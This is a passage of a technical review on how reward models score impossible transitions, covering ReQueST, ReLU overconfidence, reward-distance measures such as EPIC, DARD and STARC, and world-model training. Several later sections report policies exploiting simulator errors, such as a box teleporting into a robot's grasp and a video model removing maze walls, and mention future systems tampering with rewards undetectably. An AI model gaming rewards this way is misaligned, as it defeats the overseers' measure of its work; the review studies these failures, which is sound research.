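In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a square map without entering a trap. It started at the lower left in training, near the goal, and at the upper right in testing, near the trap. The researchers set λ to 0, and each question showed a single step from the training start to an invented position. The agent could move at most 0.01 per step on a map one unit wide, so nearly all these steps were impossible. But the simulated user labeled each step only by where it ended, so the labels were still correct for ordinary places that the agent could reach, including the trap.

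The resulting reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. The comparison methods collected feedback only on behaviour that an agent had carried out in the training environment. They learned about none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) highlights the 0% crash rate but notes that the method had been shown to work only in simulations with fairly simple dynamics.

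Reddy and colleagues designed the navigation task so that relaxing realism should help, and it did. The reward model did not learn the task from questions restricted to feasible steps. In handwritten digit recognition, where the test used digits absent from the training environment, an intermediate λ was best. In a car-racing game, where the training and test environments were similar, the best results came from questions restricted to what the learned dynamics predicted. When the method could choose the game's states freely, its trajectories were incomprehensible even with a high λ. When the navigation and digit models were tested in their training environments, ReQueST did no better than asking about real behaviour, and sometimes did worse.

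The labels came from programs, which would answer any question they were given. For the digits, the simulated user was a classifier that picks the most similar known examples, so it would return a digit for any image, even one so grainy that a person might see only noise.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replaced the simulated users with people. Contractors explored a 3D arena for 160 hours to provide data for a learned simulator. To provide the reward data, labellers spent 10 hours, split into two stints, watching short simulated clips and drawing a curve for the reward at each moment, from −1 to 1. The agent's task was to eat three apples without falling off the edge. It ate two on average and fell 3 to 20 times less often during training than a standard reinforcement-learning agent. The standard agent ate all three apples but,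 even in the best case, fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on.

The falls in the ReQueST runs happened while contractors were exploring. Removing their unsafe trajectories from the data did not significantly affect safety in testing, because the labellers had also given low rewards to positions near the edge. Rahtz and colleagues point out that some tasks have no such warning zone. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it opens its gripper.

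This reward model learned what people would say about pictures. It scored one frame at a time, so it could not have scored a teleport. The method also relies on people recognising danger when they see it. Rahtz and colleagues expect this to fail if future systems tamper with their rewards in ways people cannot recognise. People's immediate judgement would then differ from their considered preference, and the reward model would learn the immediate judgement.

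### Why networks are confident far from their data

A network with no evidence about an input could at least give probabilities near 50%. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common type of network instead gives probabilities near 100% on most inputs far enough from its training data. A ReLU is a unit that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A classifier built from such units divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every class's score is a linear function plus a constant. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually stays in one region, where each score changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have the same linear function in that region, for almost every direction of x one score exceeds the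 others by a growing, unlimited amount, and the probability of that class approaches 100%.

The Bradley–Terry formula behaves like a two-class classifier, so the argument also applies to a reward model built from ReLUs. Suppose such a model receives the corridor position as (0, 0, α, 0) and scores it 0.5α higher than doing nothing. The predicted probability that a person prefers the input is 0.88 at α = 4 and 0.99995 at α = 20, even though no one has ever observed a state with α = 20. A common remedy, temperature scaling, divides the scores by a constant chosen on held-out data, but dividing by 5 only raises the α at which the model reaches the same confidence from 20 to 100. Refusing to answer when confidence is low doesn't help either, because the model's confidence on these inputs is high.

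The theorem applies only when inputs can grow without limit, so it doesn't cover images, whose pixels have a fixed range. It also doesn't directly cover reward models built from large language models, because their inputs are strings from a finite vocabulary and their layers are not piecewise linear. The teleport is not a far-away input in the theorem's sense, since both of its frames are ordinary.

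Two remedies change the training or the network. Hein and colleagues trained image classifiers to give equal probabilities to every class on noise images and on the most confidently classified image they could find near each one. Confidence fell on noise and also on photographs from unrelated datasets, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class designed to outscore all the others far from the training data. Both methods can flag an unfamiliar input, but they can't determine whether it is better or worse than another.

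### Would the teleport set off a warning?

Some models are designed to become less confident as inputs get farther from the training data. Hein and colleagues prove this for radial basis function networks, which score an input by its closeness to stored training examples. When an input is far from all of them, every score is near zero, so each of K classes gets a probability of about 1/K, or about 50% when comparing two options.

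Distance is a poor guide to whether a transition is impossible, though. Each transition in the corridor can be written as a list of zeros and ones that marks the starting cell, the action and the next cell. Two transitions that differ in one of these parts are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, and two that differ in two are 2 apart. The impossible jump (3, left, 1) is 1.41 from the real step (3, left, 2), while four of the six possible transitions are 2 away from their nearest possible neighbour. A detector that used this distance would therefore score the jump as more familiar than most real steps missing from its training data. A network could learn a better measure of distance, but training on comparisons of possible transitions does not specifically favour one.

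In an ensemble, engineers train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights, and treat disagreement as a sign of ignorance. This fails when the networks share a bias. For instance, if the agent goes right from cell 3 and lands in cell 1, four networks that score states and actions would all give a reward of 1, so they would not disagree. Replacing two of them with networks that score only the cell entered would produce disagreement, because those two would give 0. Disagreement therefore depends on how varied the engineers make the ensemble.

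A dynamics model is better suited to the teleport than either of these, since it estimates how likely each next state is. ReQueST already computes this likelihood in the term log p(τ), which would be very low for a teleport. A low value could flag steps that the reward model should not score. This check would also flag real moves that were missing from the dynamics model's training data, and it would miss any teleport to which the dynamics model wrongly gave a high probability.

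Results on image classifiers suggest how these methods perform on unfamiliar but possible inputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested classifiers on satellite images with simulated cloud. In one case of heavy cloud, temperature scaling barely changed the calibration error, which was 0.400 without scaling and 0.403 with it. Ensembles helped somewhat but left large errors. A Gaussian process, which becomes less certain away from its data, cut overconfidence roughly in half. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that under severe shifts, adjusting a trained model's probabilities can worsen calibration.

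### Reward models under shift

Pikus and colleagues tested a reward model for summaries by replacing, deleting and inserting random words in the prompts and the answers. Accuracy fell as the answers became more garbled. With light garbling, confidence fell more slowly than accuracy, so the model was overconfident. With heavy garbling, confidence fell far enough that the model was better calibrated than on normal text.

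This result supports using the model's confidence as a warning, since a model that cannot tell two strings of nonsense apart should be near 50%. It doesn't show that the model can evaluate nonsense, because each test was scored against the human choice between the original summaries, and no one had judged the garbled ones. By the same standard, a model that always outputs 50% would be perfectly calibrated on pairs in random order.

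The paper also tests a detector called the energy score, −log(e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))), which is low when the two answers' scores are high. It detected garbled answers more easily than garbled prompts. One likely reason is that training fixes only the gaps between scores for the same prompt, while the energy score also depends on their overall level.

More recent work shows that calibration can hold under a moderate shift. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a language model estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and that probability is the reward for training another model, the policy. The researchers checked all 25,600 answers in each training run against an answer key. As the policy changed over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy. It also tracked accuracy about twice as closely as the standard judge's reward did. However, the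 policy had produced all these answers, and each had a correct label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), on fast models that pass difficult cases to slower ones, still lists as an open question which signals reliably show that an input is off-distribution.

A model that abstains needs a threshold set from data. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) lets language models decline to answer questions so as to keep their error rate below a target. With a threshold set on an easier dataset, two of the three models had error rates several times the target on a harder one. Recalibrating on 25 labelled questions from the harder dataset brought errors back under control in every case, though the models then answered fewer questions. For a 5% target, the method always abstains if it has fewer than 19 labels.

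Developers could try the same with a reward model and impossible events. They would write a few dozen descriptions of teleports, ask annotators to judge them, and set the threshold from the answers. The resulting error rate would apply only to similar descriptions, and an error would mean disagreeing with the annotators' answers. To control errors about considered preferences, the developers would have to give annotators enough detail and time to form such preferences, and allow "no preference" as an answer.

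## Should a measure of reward-model quality include impossible transitions?

Developers who have trained several reward models need to know which one is closest to what people want. In a research benchmark, where the true reward is known, they can measure each model's distance from it. A learned reward's scores for impossible transitions are more or less arbitrary, so counting them can make a good model look bad, but ignoring them can hide an error that matters once the world changes and those transitions become possible. Some of the distance measures researchers have built count impossible transitions, and others ignore them.

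### Why subtraction fails

The obvious measure adds up the squared differences between two rewards over every transition. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, explain that this measure can be large when two rewards rank policies identically and small when they lead to very different behaviour. If we multiply the corridor's true reward by 100, every policy keeps its rank, but the reward for entering cell 4 changes by 99. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for entering cell 4 differ by only 0.02, yet the agent goes to the goal under the first and stays away under the second. Potential shaping can also change every reward without changing the best behaviour.

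The usual alternative is to train a policy on the learned reward and measure its true return. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method. It takes a lot of computation, and a low return may be due to the training algorithm rather than the learned reward. A high return can also be misleading. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B third. The agent goes to A and gets the highest possible true return. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent will go to C, the user's least favourite.

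### How EPIC compares two rewards

Gleave and colleagues proposed a measure called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, which needs no policy training. It first converts each reward to a canonical form that removes shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The lower-case letters stand for the transition being scored. S and S′ are random states drawn independently from the same distribution, and A is a random action drawn from a distribution over actions. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term, γ²E[Φ] − γΦ(s′) to the second, Φ(s) − γE[Φ] to the third and γE[Φ] − γ²E[Φ] to the fourth. These additions sum to zero, so a reward and its shaped version have the same canonical form.

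Most of the transitions in EPIC's averages are impossible because EPIC samples S′ without regard to the current state or action. In the corridor, the average for leaving cell 3 covers two actions and four landing cells, but only two of those eight transitions are possible.

The second step takes a sample of transitions from a *coverage distribution*, which the researcher chooses, and calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards across the sample. The Pearson distance is

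D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The Pearson distance between two rewards is 0 if they are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. Correlation ignores scale, so multiplying a reward by 100 doesn't change the distance.

The EPIC distance between the corridor's true reward R₁ and the reward R₂, which also pays 50 for the impossible jump from cell 3 to cell 1, is 0.87, although the two rank every policy in the closed corridor identically. This calculation assumes that the episode continues after the goal, with the agent staying in cell 4 and earning 0. The random states and actions are uniform, and the coverage distribution contains only the six possible steps that start in cells 1 to 3. The jump raises the average reward for leaving cell 3 by 50/8 = 6.25 and the overall average by 50/32 ≈ 1.56. These changes lower the canonical reward for stepping into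 the goal from 0.58 to −7.08 and raise the one for stepping from cell 2 to cell 3 from −0.19 to 4.03.

### The case for counting teleports

Gleave and colleagues include impossible transitions because a transition that is impossible in training may become possible in deployment. For example, a measure that ignored R₂'s jump would give no warning of what happens when the door opens.

Another example is a pair of rewards for a small grid with a cliff. If every move succeeds, both have the same best route. If the agent sometimes slips, the best route under one reward is longer and stays farther from the edge. The EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.27 even when it is computed only from moves in the grid without slipping. Someone using the rollout method in that grid could wrongly conclude that the rewards are equivalent.

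EPIC also comes with a guarantee. An agent that follows the best policy for reward B instead of reward A has a regret under A of at most

16K · ‖A‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

K measures how well the coverage distribution represents the transitions the two best policies make. The guarantee holds for any dynamics if the coverage is adequate, but it is loose. With uniform coverage of all 32 transitions in the corridor, K can be as high as 32, which makes 16K / (1 − γ) equal to 5,120. A distance of 0.001 then guarantees only that the regret is below about five times the norm (overall size) of the true reward, which is more than the agent could lose. Limiting coverage to the eight possible transitions makes the bound four times tighter, but the bound then applies only to the closed corridor.

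For this reason, Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions and note that sampling states and next states independently wastes effort on teleports. This advice applies only to the second step, so the canonical form still averages over teleports even if every sampled transition is possible.

Coverage can also miss feasible transitions. In a maze where an agent has to get round a wall, Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Policies trained on Mirage had a return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.00005 when computed on transitions from an expert, who never goes near the spot, and 0.397 when computed on a mixture of expert and random behaviour.

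### DARD and the leftover term

Wulfe and colleagues object that EPIC's averages depend on scores nobody should trust, such as a learned reward for a teleporting home robot. Their own measure, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the dynamics to choose the next states:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is a state that can follow s′. The first two averages therefore contain only possible transitions. The last average pairs S′ with S″, which may be impossible to reach from S′ in one step.

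This can go wrong in the corridor. For the step left from cell 2 to cell 1, S′ is either 1 or 3, the cells the agent can reach from 2, and S″ is either 1 or 2, the cells it can reach from 1. If the two actions are independent, as in the paper's implementation, a quarter of the pairs are the impossible jump from 3 to 1. The DARD distance between R₁ and R₂ is 0.75, not much below EPIC's 0.87. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge the leftover term but argue that its transitions are much closer to real ones than EPIC's are. They found that learned rewards were fairly insensitive to it. A smooth network may well give sensible rewards to impossible transitions that are close to real ones, but the formula doesn't ensure this.

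### What happened in the experiments

Wulfe and colleagues compared the two measures in two simulated environments. In the first, Bouncing Balls, an agent steers towards a goal while other balls bounce around it. EPIC pairs states at random, so all the balls teleport at once in its transitions. The figures below use transitions from an agent that acts at random.

One hand-written reward returned a shaped version of the true reward on feasible transitions and random noise on impossible ones. Its distance from the true reward was 0.642 under EPIC and 0 under DARD. A policy trained on it earned 12.2 per episode, while one trained on the same shaped reward without the noise earned 12.0. EPIC gave the same distance as plain Pearson, which uses no canonical form, probably because the noise averages out to roughly zero, so EPIC's correction terms canceled almost none of the shaping.

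The learned rewards followed the same pattern. A network fitted to the shaped reward by regression had a distance of 0.690 under EPIC and 0.028 under DARD. The researchers then trained a second network on randomly paired states, like the ones EPIC samples. EPIC's distance fell to 0.014, but the return was 11.9 instead of 12.0, a difference within the margin of error. Better scores on impossible transitions didn't help the agent because it never made any.

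The researchers designed this test to be difficult for EPIC. They gave the networks the squared distance between each ball's old and new positions because this feature would cause errors on unfamiliar transitions. The retraining also relied on a formula that could supply a reward for any teleport, whereas with human feedback a person would have had to judge the teleports.

In the second environment, Reacher, a robot arm reaches for a target, and the networks received no such feature. A reward learned by regression produced a policy with a return of 82.3, while one learned from preference comparisons produced a return of only 32.8. EPIC ranked the preference model as closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165 against 0.182 for the regression model. That gap is only about 1.5 standard errors over five runs, so the order could easily reverse in a repeat. The clearer result is that EPIC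 failed to separate two models of very different quality. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.050 for regression and 0.064 for preferences, a gap of nearly five standard errors.

Gleave and colleagues had reported better results for EPIC. In their maze, two learned rewards with EPIC distances of 0.036 and 0.069 led to good policies, and two with distances of 0.57 and 0.78 led to bad ones. This remained true when they moved the wall and trained new policies. But Wulfe and colleagues point out that the true reward in this maze depends only on the current state and action. The learned rewards therefore tended not to depend on the next state, so impossible transitions did little to distort the EPIC distances.

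DARD did badly in the same maze. It compares each transition with its neighbours, so if the neighbours all have nearly the same reward, it mostly picks up noise. It gave a well-fitted regression model a distance of 0.195, which fell to 0.016 when each time step was five times longer.

DARD also depends on its model of the dynamics, so it can leave out transitions that the model wrongly treats as impossible. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a driving simulator that was trained on data with few collisions and never predicts one. Two rewards that differ only on collisions could then look identical, unless the comparison data include some crashes.

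### Removing impossible transitions altogether

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of measures that leave out impossible transitions completely. They assume that every state is reachable, and simply delete any that are not. Their canonical form then removes S′-redistribution as well as shaping. A change to the reward of an impossible transition is a case of S′-redistribution, so it disappears too. One way to do this is

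C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ follows the dynamics and V is the expected return, under R, of some fixed policy. The result shows how much better or worse an action is than carrying on with that policy. It is the same for every s′, so the reward for an impossible landing has nowhere to enter. STARC then divides each canonical reward by its size and measures the distance between the two.

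Suppose the fixed policy always goes right. In the closed corridor, going left from cell 3 has a canonical reward of 0 − 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.19 under both R₁ and R₂, and the distance between R₁ and R₂ is 0. If the door opens, the same action leads to cell 1. Its canonical reward is then −0.271 under R₁ and 49.729 under R₂, and the distance is 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC measure is both sound and complete in finite environments. A measure is *sound* if a small distance between the learned and true rewards guarantees a small loss. When an agent switches to a policy that scores at least as high under the learned reward as its old one, the true return it loses is at most a constant times the distance times the gap between the best and worst possible returns. A measure is *complete* if a large distance guarantees that some such switch would lose a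 lot of true return. The STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they give the same ranking of all policies.

EPIC is not sound in this sense, and the proof shows that impossible transitions can hide a real disagreement between rewards as well as create a false one. Suppose one reward gives +1 for entering cell 4, another gives −1, and both give 1,000 for the forbidden jump. The two rewards favor opposite behavior in the closed corridor, but the EPIC distance between them is only 0.003 because the shared 1,000 dominates EPIC's averages. This doesn't contradict EPIC's guarantee, because the loss it allows is proportional to the size of the whole reward, including the 1,000 that no agent can receive. Skalse and colleagues argue that the loss should be compared with what the agent could actually gain.

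The table gives the distances for both pairs on a scale from 0 to 1. EPIC and DARD use the closed corridor's six steps as coverage.

| Rewards compared | EPIC | DARD | STARC, door closed | STARC, door open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ and R₂ | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 1 and −1 for the goal, both with 1,000 for the jump | 0.003 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.0002 |

In both rows, EPIC is close to the distance for the open corridor and far from the distance for the closed corridor. These examples favour that result because the only impossible transition with a large reward is the one the door makes possible. In general, EPIC combines all conceivable transitions, including many that would remain impossible after any renovation.

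EPIC is imperfect even as a measure of behaviour in every possible world. Skalse and colleagues describe two rewards that are zero except for one action in one state. The first gives 1 if the agent stays put and a small positive amount if it moves to another state, and the other swaps these amounts. Whatever the dynamics, the agent can only choose whether to take the action, and neither reward ever penalises it. The two rewards therefore rank policies identically in every world, but EPIC assigns them a positive distance.

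Skalse and colleagues tested the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.856 for STARC, 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. A different norm raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. Regret was calculated in the same environment as the distance, so the test favors STARC and does not count EPIC's ability to handle a change of dynamics. The rewards were also randomly generated, so the test does not show how well any of the measures handles the errors of a trained network.

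STARC is harder to use outside small environments. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate it from samples, on a scale from 0 to 2. The estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimate for the true reward and its negative was 1.71. The estimates still ranked the five test rewards correctly, so they could help a developer choose between models, but not decide whether a model is good enough.

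### When most transitions have no recorded reward

Sometimes the only information available is a table of transitions and their rewards, with no reward function to query. An impossible transition then has no reward at all, not even an arbitrary one. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) studies this case. In a ten-by-ten grid there are 10,000 ways to pair a starting cell with a landing cell, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. The other 9,600 or more pairs would be missing from the table no matter how much data was collected.

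EPIC's sample formula divides by the full number of transitions even when some are missing, which distorts its averages. Nyanhongo and colleagues showed this with eight states and randomly shaped versions of one reward, which should all have the same canonical value. The values were the same when every transition was present, but their standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

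Nyanhongo and colleagues' alternative, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), builds its averages from transitions in the data. Different transitions then lead to different sets of next states, and the shaping no longer cancels by itself, so SRRD adds four more averages to cancel the remainder. Two of these can still require impossible pairs, but they are constructed so that some of the pairs they need are likely to be in the data. Nyanhongo and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the leftover shaping for each method. DARD's limit is two-thirds of EPIC's and SRRD's is one-third, though a smaller upper limit doesn't guarantee a smaller error in a particular case.

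SRRD did better than EPIC and DARD in the experiments. One experiment compared samples from a reward and a shaped copy of it, in a grid where the agent could move only to neighbouring cells. The correct distance was 0, and SRRD came much closer to it than the other measures, while EPIC did hardly better than a comparison with no canonical form. Another experiment used the distances to identify which agent a reward had come from, across 28 combinations of environment and reward type. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of them and than DARD in 24. With game scores from StarCraft II, for example, it identified 76.5% of the agents correctly, compared with 67.4% for EPIC and 69.5% for DARD.

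### Measuring quality without a true reward

All of these measures need a second reward to compare with, and the true reward is seldom available outside benchmarks. Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, avoid this problem by using pairs of trajectories in which people preferred one to the other. They train a policy to imitate the rejected trajectories, then improve it step by step towards the preferred ones, which gives a series of policies in a known order of quality. The candidate reward model then scores trajectories from each policy. Their measure, PPAC, is the rank correlation between the order implied by those scores and the known order.

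The reward model is scored only on what these policies do, so the evaluation never includes an impossible transition. R₂ would score perfectly in the closed corridor. The known order depends on the assumption that the preferred trajectories come from an optimal expert. If people only preferred the better of two poor attempts, the series would improve towards the wrong target.

### This world or any world?

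If an environment's dynamics will stay the same, a measure of reward-model quality should exclude impossible transitions. They cannot affect any policy's return, and the corridor and Bouncing Balls both show that counting them can outweigh the differences that do affect it. STARC is the best-justified choice if developers can estimate it well enough, and SRRD is useful when they have only a table of recorded rewards.

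If the dynamics may change, developers can recalculate the STARC distance with the new dynamics, as Skalse and colleagues suggest. The last column of the table shows the result for the open door. This is more informative than one EPIC distance because it shows which change would cause problems, but developers have to think of the change first. EPIC does not require a list of possible changes, and a large EPIC distance can show that two rewards might diverge under other dynamics. However, a large distance is weak evidence that a model trained only on possible transitions is worse than its rivals, because its training data do not determine the rewards for impossible ones.

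EPIC's comparison also needs a benchmark that scores impossible transitions correctly. The experiments used a formula as the benchmark. For tasks without a formula, Gleave and colleagues suggest training a benchmark reward on a large set of human data and comparing other models with it. If those data contain only transitions that happened, the benchmark's scores for impossible transitions are as arbitrary as the other models' scores.

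## When does a system itself ask for the reward of an impossible state?

The impossible jump from cell 3 to cell 1 cannot affect an agent that learns by walking the real corridor. But many agents learn partly or wholly in a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the next state after each action. Suppose a world model of the closed corridor wrongly predicts that going left from cell 3 leads to cell 1. Under R₂, which pays 50 for this jump, repeating it appears far better than walking to the goal, so the agent learns to go left at cell 3. In the real corridor, going left takes it to cell 2, so it walks between cells 2 and 3 forever and gets a return of 0. A STARC distance calculated with the real dynamics would not reveal the problem, so developers would have to calculate it with the simulator's dynamics.

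A system can predict rewards for impossible states during training, without anyone constructing a strange input. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes how the DreamerV3 method improves a policy on imagined trajectories, using the states and rewards that its world model predicts. If a predicted state is impossible, the policy still learns from its predicted reward. According to the survey, prediction errors in planning affect the choice of the next action, while errors in imagined training spread through the policy and its value estimates.

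### An explosion the game never draws

Erik Talvitie's *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* illustrates the problem with a video game called Shooter. The agent controls a spaceship that moves left and right at the bottom of the screen and fires bullets up at three targets. It loses 1 point for each shot and gains 10 points for a hit, or 20 if the bullet strikes the middle of the target. When a target is hit, it explodes in a pattern that shows which reward the agent received.

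The simulator predicts each pixel of the next screen from a 7-by-5 patch of pixels around it on the current screen. When a bullet is just below a target, some of the target's pixels are too far from the bullet for their patches to include it. The simulator cannot predict that these pixels are about to explode, so it draws a malformed explosion that the real game never shows.

Neither real play nor the rules of the game can determine a reward for this screen. A reward function could give it any value and still be accurate on every screen the game can produce. The obvious hand-written function checks for the real explosion patterns, finds none and returns 0, so a planner would predict no reward for hitting the target. Talvitie argues that the best value for planning is 20, because the real game would have given a reward of 20 at that moment.

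### Measuring reward error where the simulator goes

Talvitie's planner tries each possible next action in the simulator, continues with random actions and picks the action with the highest average return. It chooses badly if those averages are wrong. To bound the error, imagine running the same actions in the real game and in the simulator from the same starting point. Theorem 5 states that

ε ≤ Σ γ^(t−1) · E[ |R(s, a) − R̂(z, a)| ], summed over steps t = 1 to T

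- ε is the average gap between the true return of the random continuations and the simulator's estimate of it.
- T is the number of simulated steps, and γ is the discount.
- s is the real state at step t, z is the simulated state at the same step, and a is the action taken in both.
- R is the true reward, and R̂ is the learned one.
- E is the average over starting points and action sequences.

Talvitie calls the right-hand side the hallucinated reward error. The planner loses at most 4/(1 − γ) times ε in true return, plus terms for the planner's limitations.

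The usual bound adds the reward model's error on real states to a second term, which is twice the largest possible reward multiplied by the chance that the simulator produces a wrong state. Suppose a simulated run is correct except for one malformed explosion at the fourth step, where the real game gives a reward of 20. Shooter's rewards span 21 points, from −1 to 20, so with γ = 0.9 the usual bound adds 2 × 21 × 0.9³ ≈ 30.6 whatever score the reward model gives the explosion. Theorem 5 adds 0.9³ × 20 ≈ 14.6 if the score is 0, and nothing if the score is 20.

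Theorem 6 proves that the new bound, given in Theorem 5, is never larger than the usual one. When the simulated and real states match, both bounds include the ordinary reward error. When they differ, the usual bound uses the largest possible reward error, while the new bound uses the actual error. Both theorems assume that the real environment is deterministic and that the simulated actions don't depend on the state, as with random actions. They therefore don't directly cover policies that choose actions based on the simulated state, which most of the newer systems below use.

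### Pairing simulated states with real rewards

The bound suggests a training method. Ordinary reward learning pairs a real screen with the reward the game gave for it. Talvitie runs the game and the simulator side by side with the same actions and pairs each simulated screen with the real reward from the same step, so the malformed explosion appears in the training data with a reward of 20. Each round, the method collects 500 such runs, retrains the simulator and reward model, and makes a new plan. The method requires an environment that can be reset to chosen starting states, which is easy in a game but hard with a physical robot.

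Talvitie compared three reward functions: the hand-written "perfect" one, one learned from real screens and one learned from simulated screens. Each was tested with two ways of training the simulator. In standard training, the simulator learns to predict the next real screen from the current real screen. In "hallucinated" training, it learns to predict the next real screen from the current simulated screen, so it learns to recover from its own errors. Each result is an average over 50 trials.

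In one version of the game, the simulator used a 7-by-7 patch, large enough to predict every pixel. Standard simulator training did about as well as planning with a perfect simulator. Hallucinated training made the simulator slightly less accurate, and the perfect reward then did worse than either learned reward. The reward learned from real screens happened to give sensible scores to slightly wrong screens, though nothing in its training ensured this. The reward learned from simulated screens compensated for the less accurate simulator.

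In another version, the bullseyes moved from side to side. The simulator received only one screen at a time, so it could not determine which way they were moving. Under standard training, its errors compounded until the simulated screens were useless, while hallucinated training gave much better results. In both cases, the planner did best with the reward learned from simulated screens, which raised it above random play even with the standard simulator.

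The version with the malformed explosions used the smaller patch. Standard simulator training failed again, and this time hallucinated training with the perfect reward also failed. The reward learned from real screens did poorly. The reward learned from simulated screens did about as well as planning with a perfect simulator, although the simulator still could not draw the explosion correctly.

### The right score belongs to one simulator

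The value of 20 is correct only if the malformed explosion stands for a bullet hitting the middle of a target. A second simulator with a different flaw might draw the same picture for a hit on the edge, which should score 10. If one simulator draws it for both kinds of hit, and 70% of them are in the middle, a reward model trained to minimise squared error would learn the average, 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 17, which is not the correct score for either.

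The conflict is sharper in the corridor, where the same transition can require two different rewards. Suppose a simulator correctly ends the episode when the agent goes right from cell 3, but wrongly shows the agent in cell 1. The real agent has reached the goal, so the transition (3, right, 1) should score 1. If someone opens a trapdoor in front of the goal, the same transition really happens and should score 0. A reward model that has learned to compensate for one simulator's errors may therefore be wrong in another simulator or in a changed world.

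This kind of score also differs from a human judgement of the state. In ReQueST, people label simulated behaviour, so they would have to rate the malformed explosion and could only guess what had happened in the real game. If the picture showed a robot crushing a vase, they would give it a low score, even if the simulator was wrong and the real vase was safe.

### How policies exploit larger simulators

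Policies also exploit errors in newer world models, which generate video or detailed game states. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained a policy in a simulator of a battle game in which two teams of five heroes fight over towers. The reward was the game's own with different weights, computed by a formula from simulated states, much like Shooter's perfect reward. Safely collecting experience points earned too much reward in the simulator, and the reward also penalised deaths, so the policy learned to stop fighting. In two training runs, it repeatedly reached about 30 wins in 60 real games on the stronger side of the map, then fell to between 0 and 8 wins within four to six updates.

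Nothing Kieto measured inside the simulator gave a useful warning. During a collapse, simulated reward correlated with real wins at only 0.23, while the number of kills in real games correlated with them at 0.84. The simulator had looked accurate on its original data, but in the final policy's own games it predicted 1.79 times as many tower falls as happened. These figures do not distinguish impossible events from possible ones that the simulator predicted too often.

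Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, found a policy that exploited an impossible transition. They were training a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. In the simulator, the policy moved the robot's hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another run, the hand pulled the box closer without touching it. The reward model scored each frame separately, by whether it looked like part of a demonstration. A frame with the box in the robot's hand deserves a high score, so the reward model could score every frame correctly while the policy learned something useless.

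In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also judged generated frames with a classifier trained on labelled examples of success. Their world model sometimes showed a robot arm grasping an object when the same actions failed in reality. During training, the success rate in the world model could keep rising while the rate in the target environment lagged behind.

The problem is more direct when the reward trains the video generator itself. In *Wan-R1* (2026), a model that generates videos of an agent solving a maze could score well on the agent's path by removing walls in later frames, so the researchers added a reward term for keeping the maze intact. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) reports that an existing reward model gave a physically invalid robot video 3.0 out of 5 for physics.

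### How long can a simulation be trusted?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a simulator exploitable if one policy has a higher value than another in the simulator but a lower value in the real environment. The paper proves that this is unavoidable if the available policies include every small variation on at least one randomised policy. The only exceptions are when the simulator and the real environment rank all the policies identically, or when either gives them all the same value. The theorem uses the same reward function in both environments, so exploitation can occur even if no reward is wrong.

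Small disagreements may not matter, so the paper also asks when the simulator and reality can disagree by more than ε in each direction. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next states for any state and action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no such disagreement exists as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

H = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

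With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Making the simulator ten times more accurate increases it only to about 33. The bound is tight, meaning that any longer horizon is unsafe for some simulator with that error, though a particular simulator may be safe for longer.

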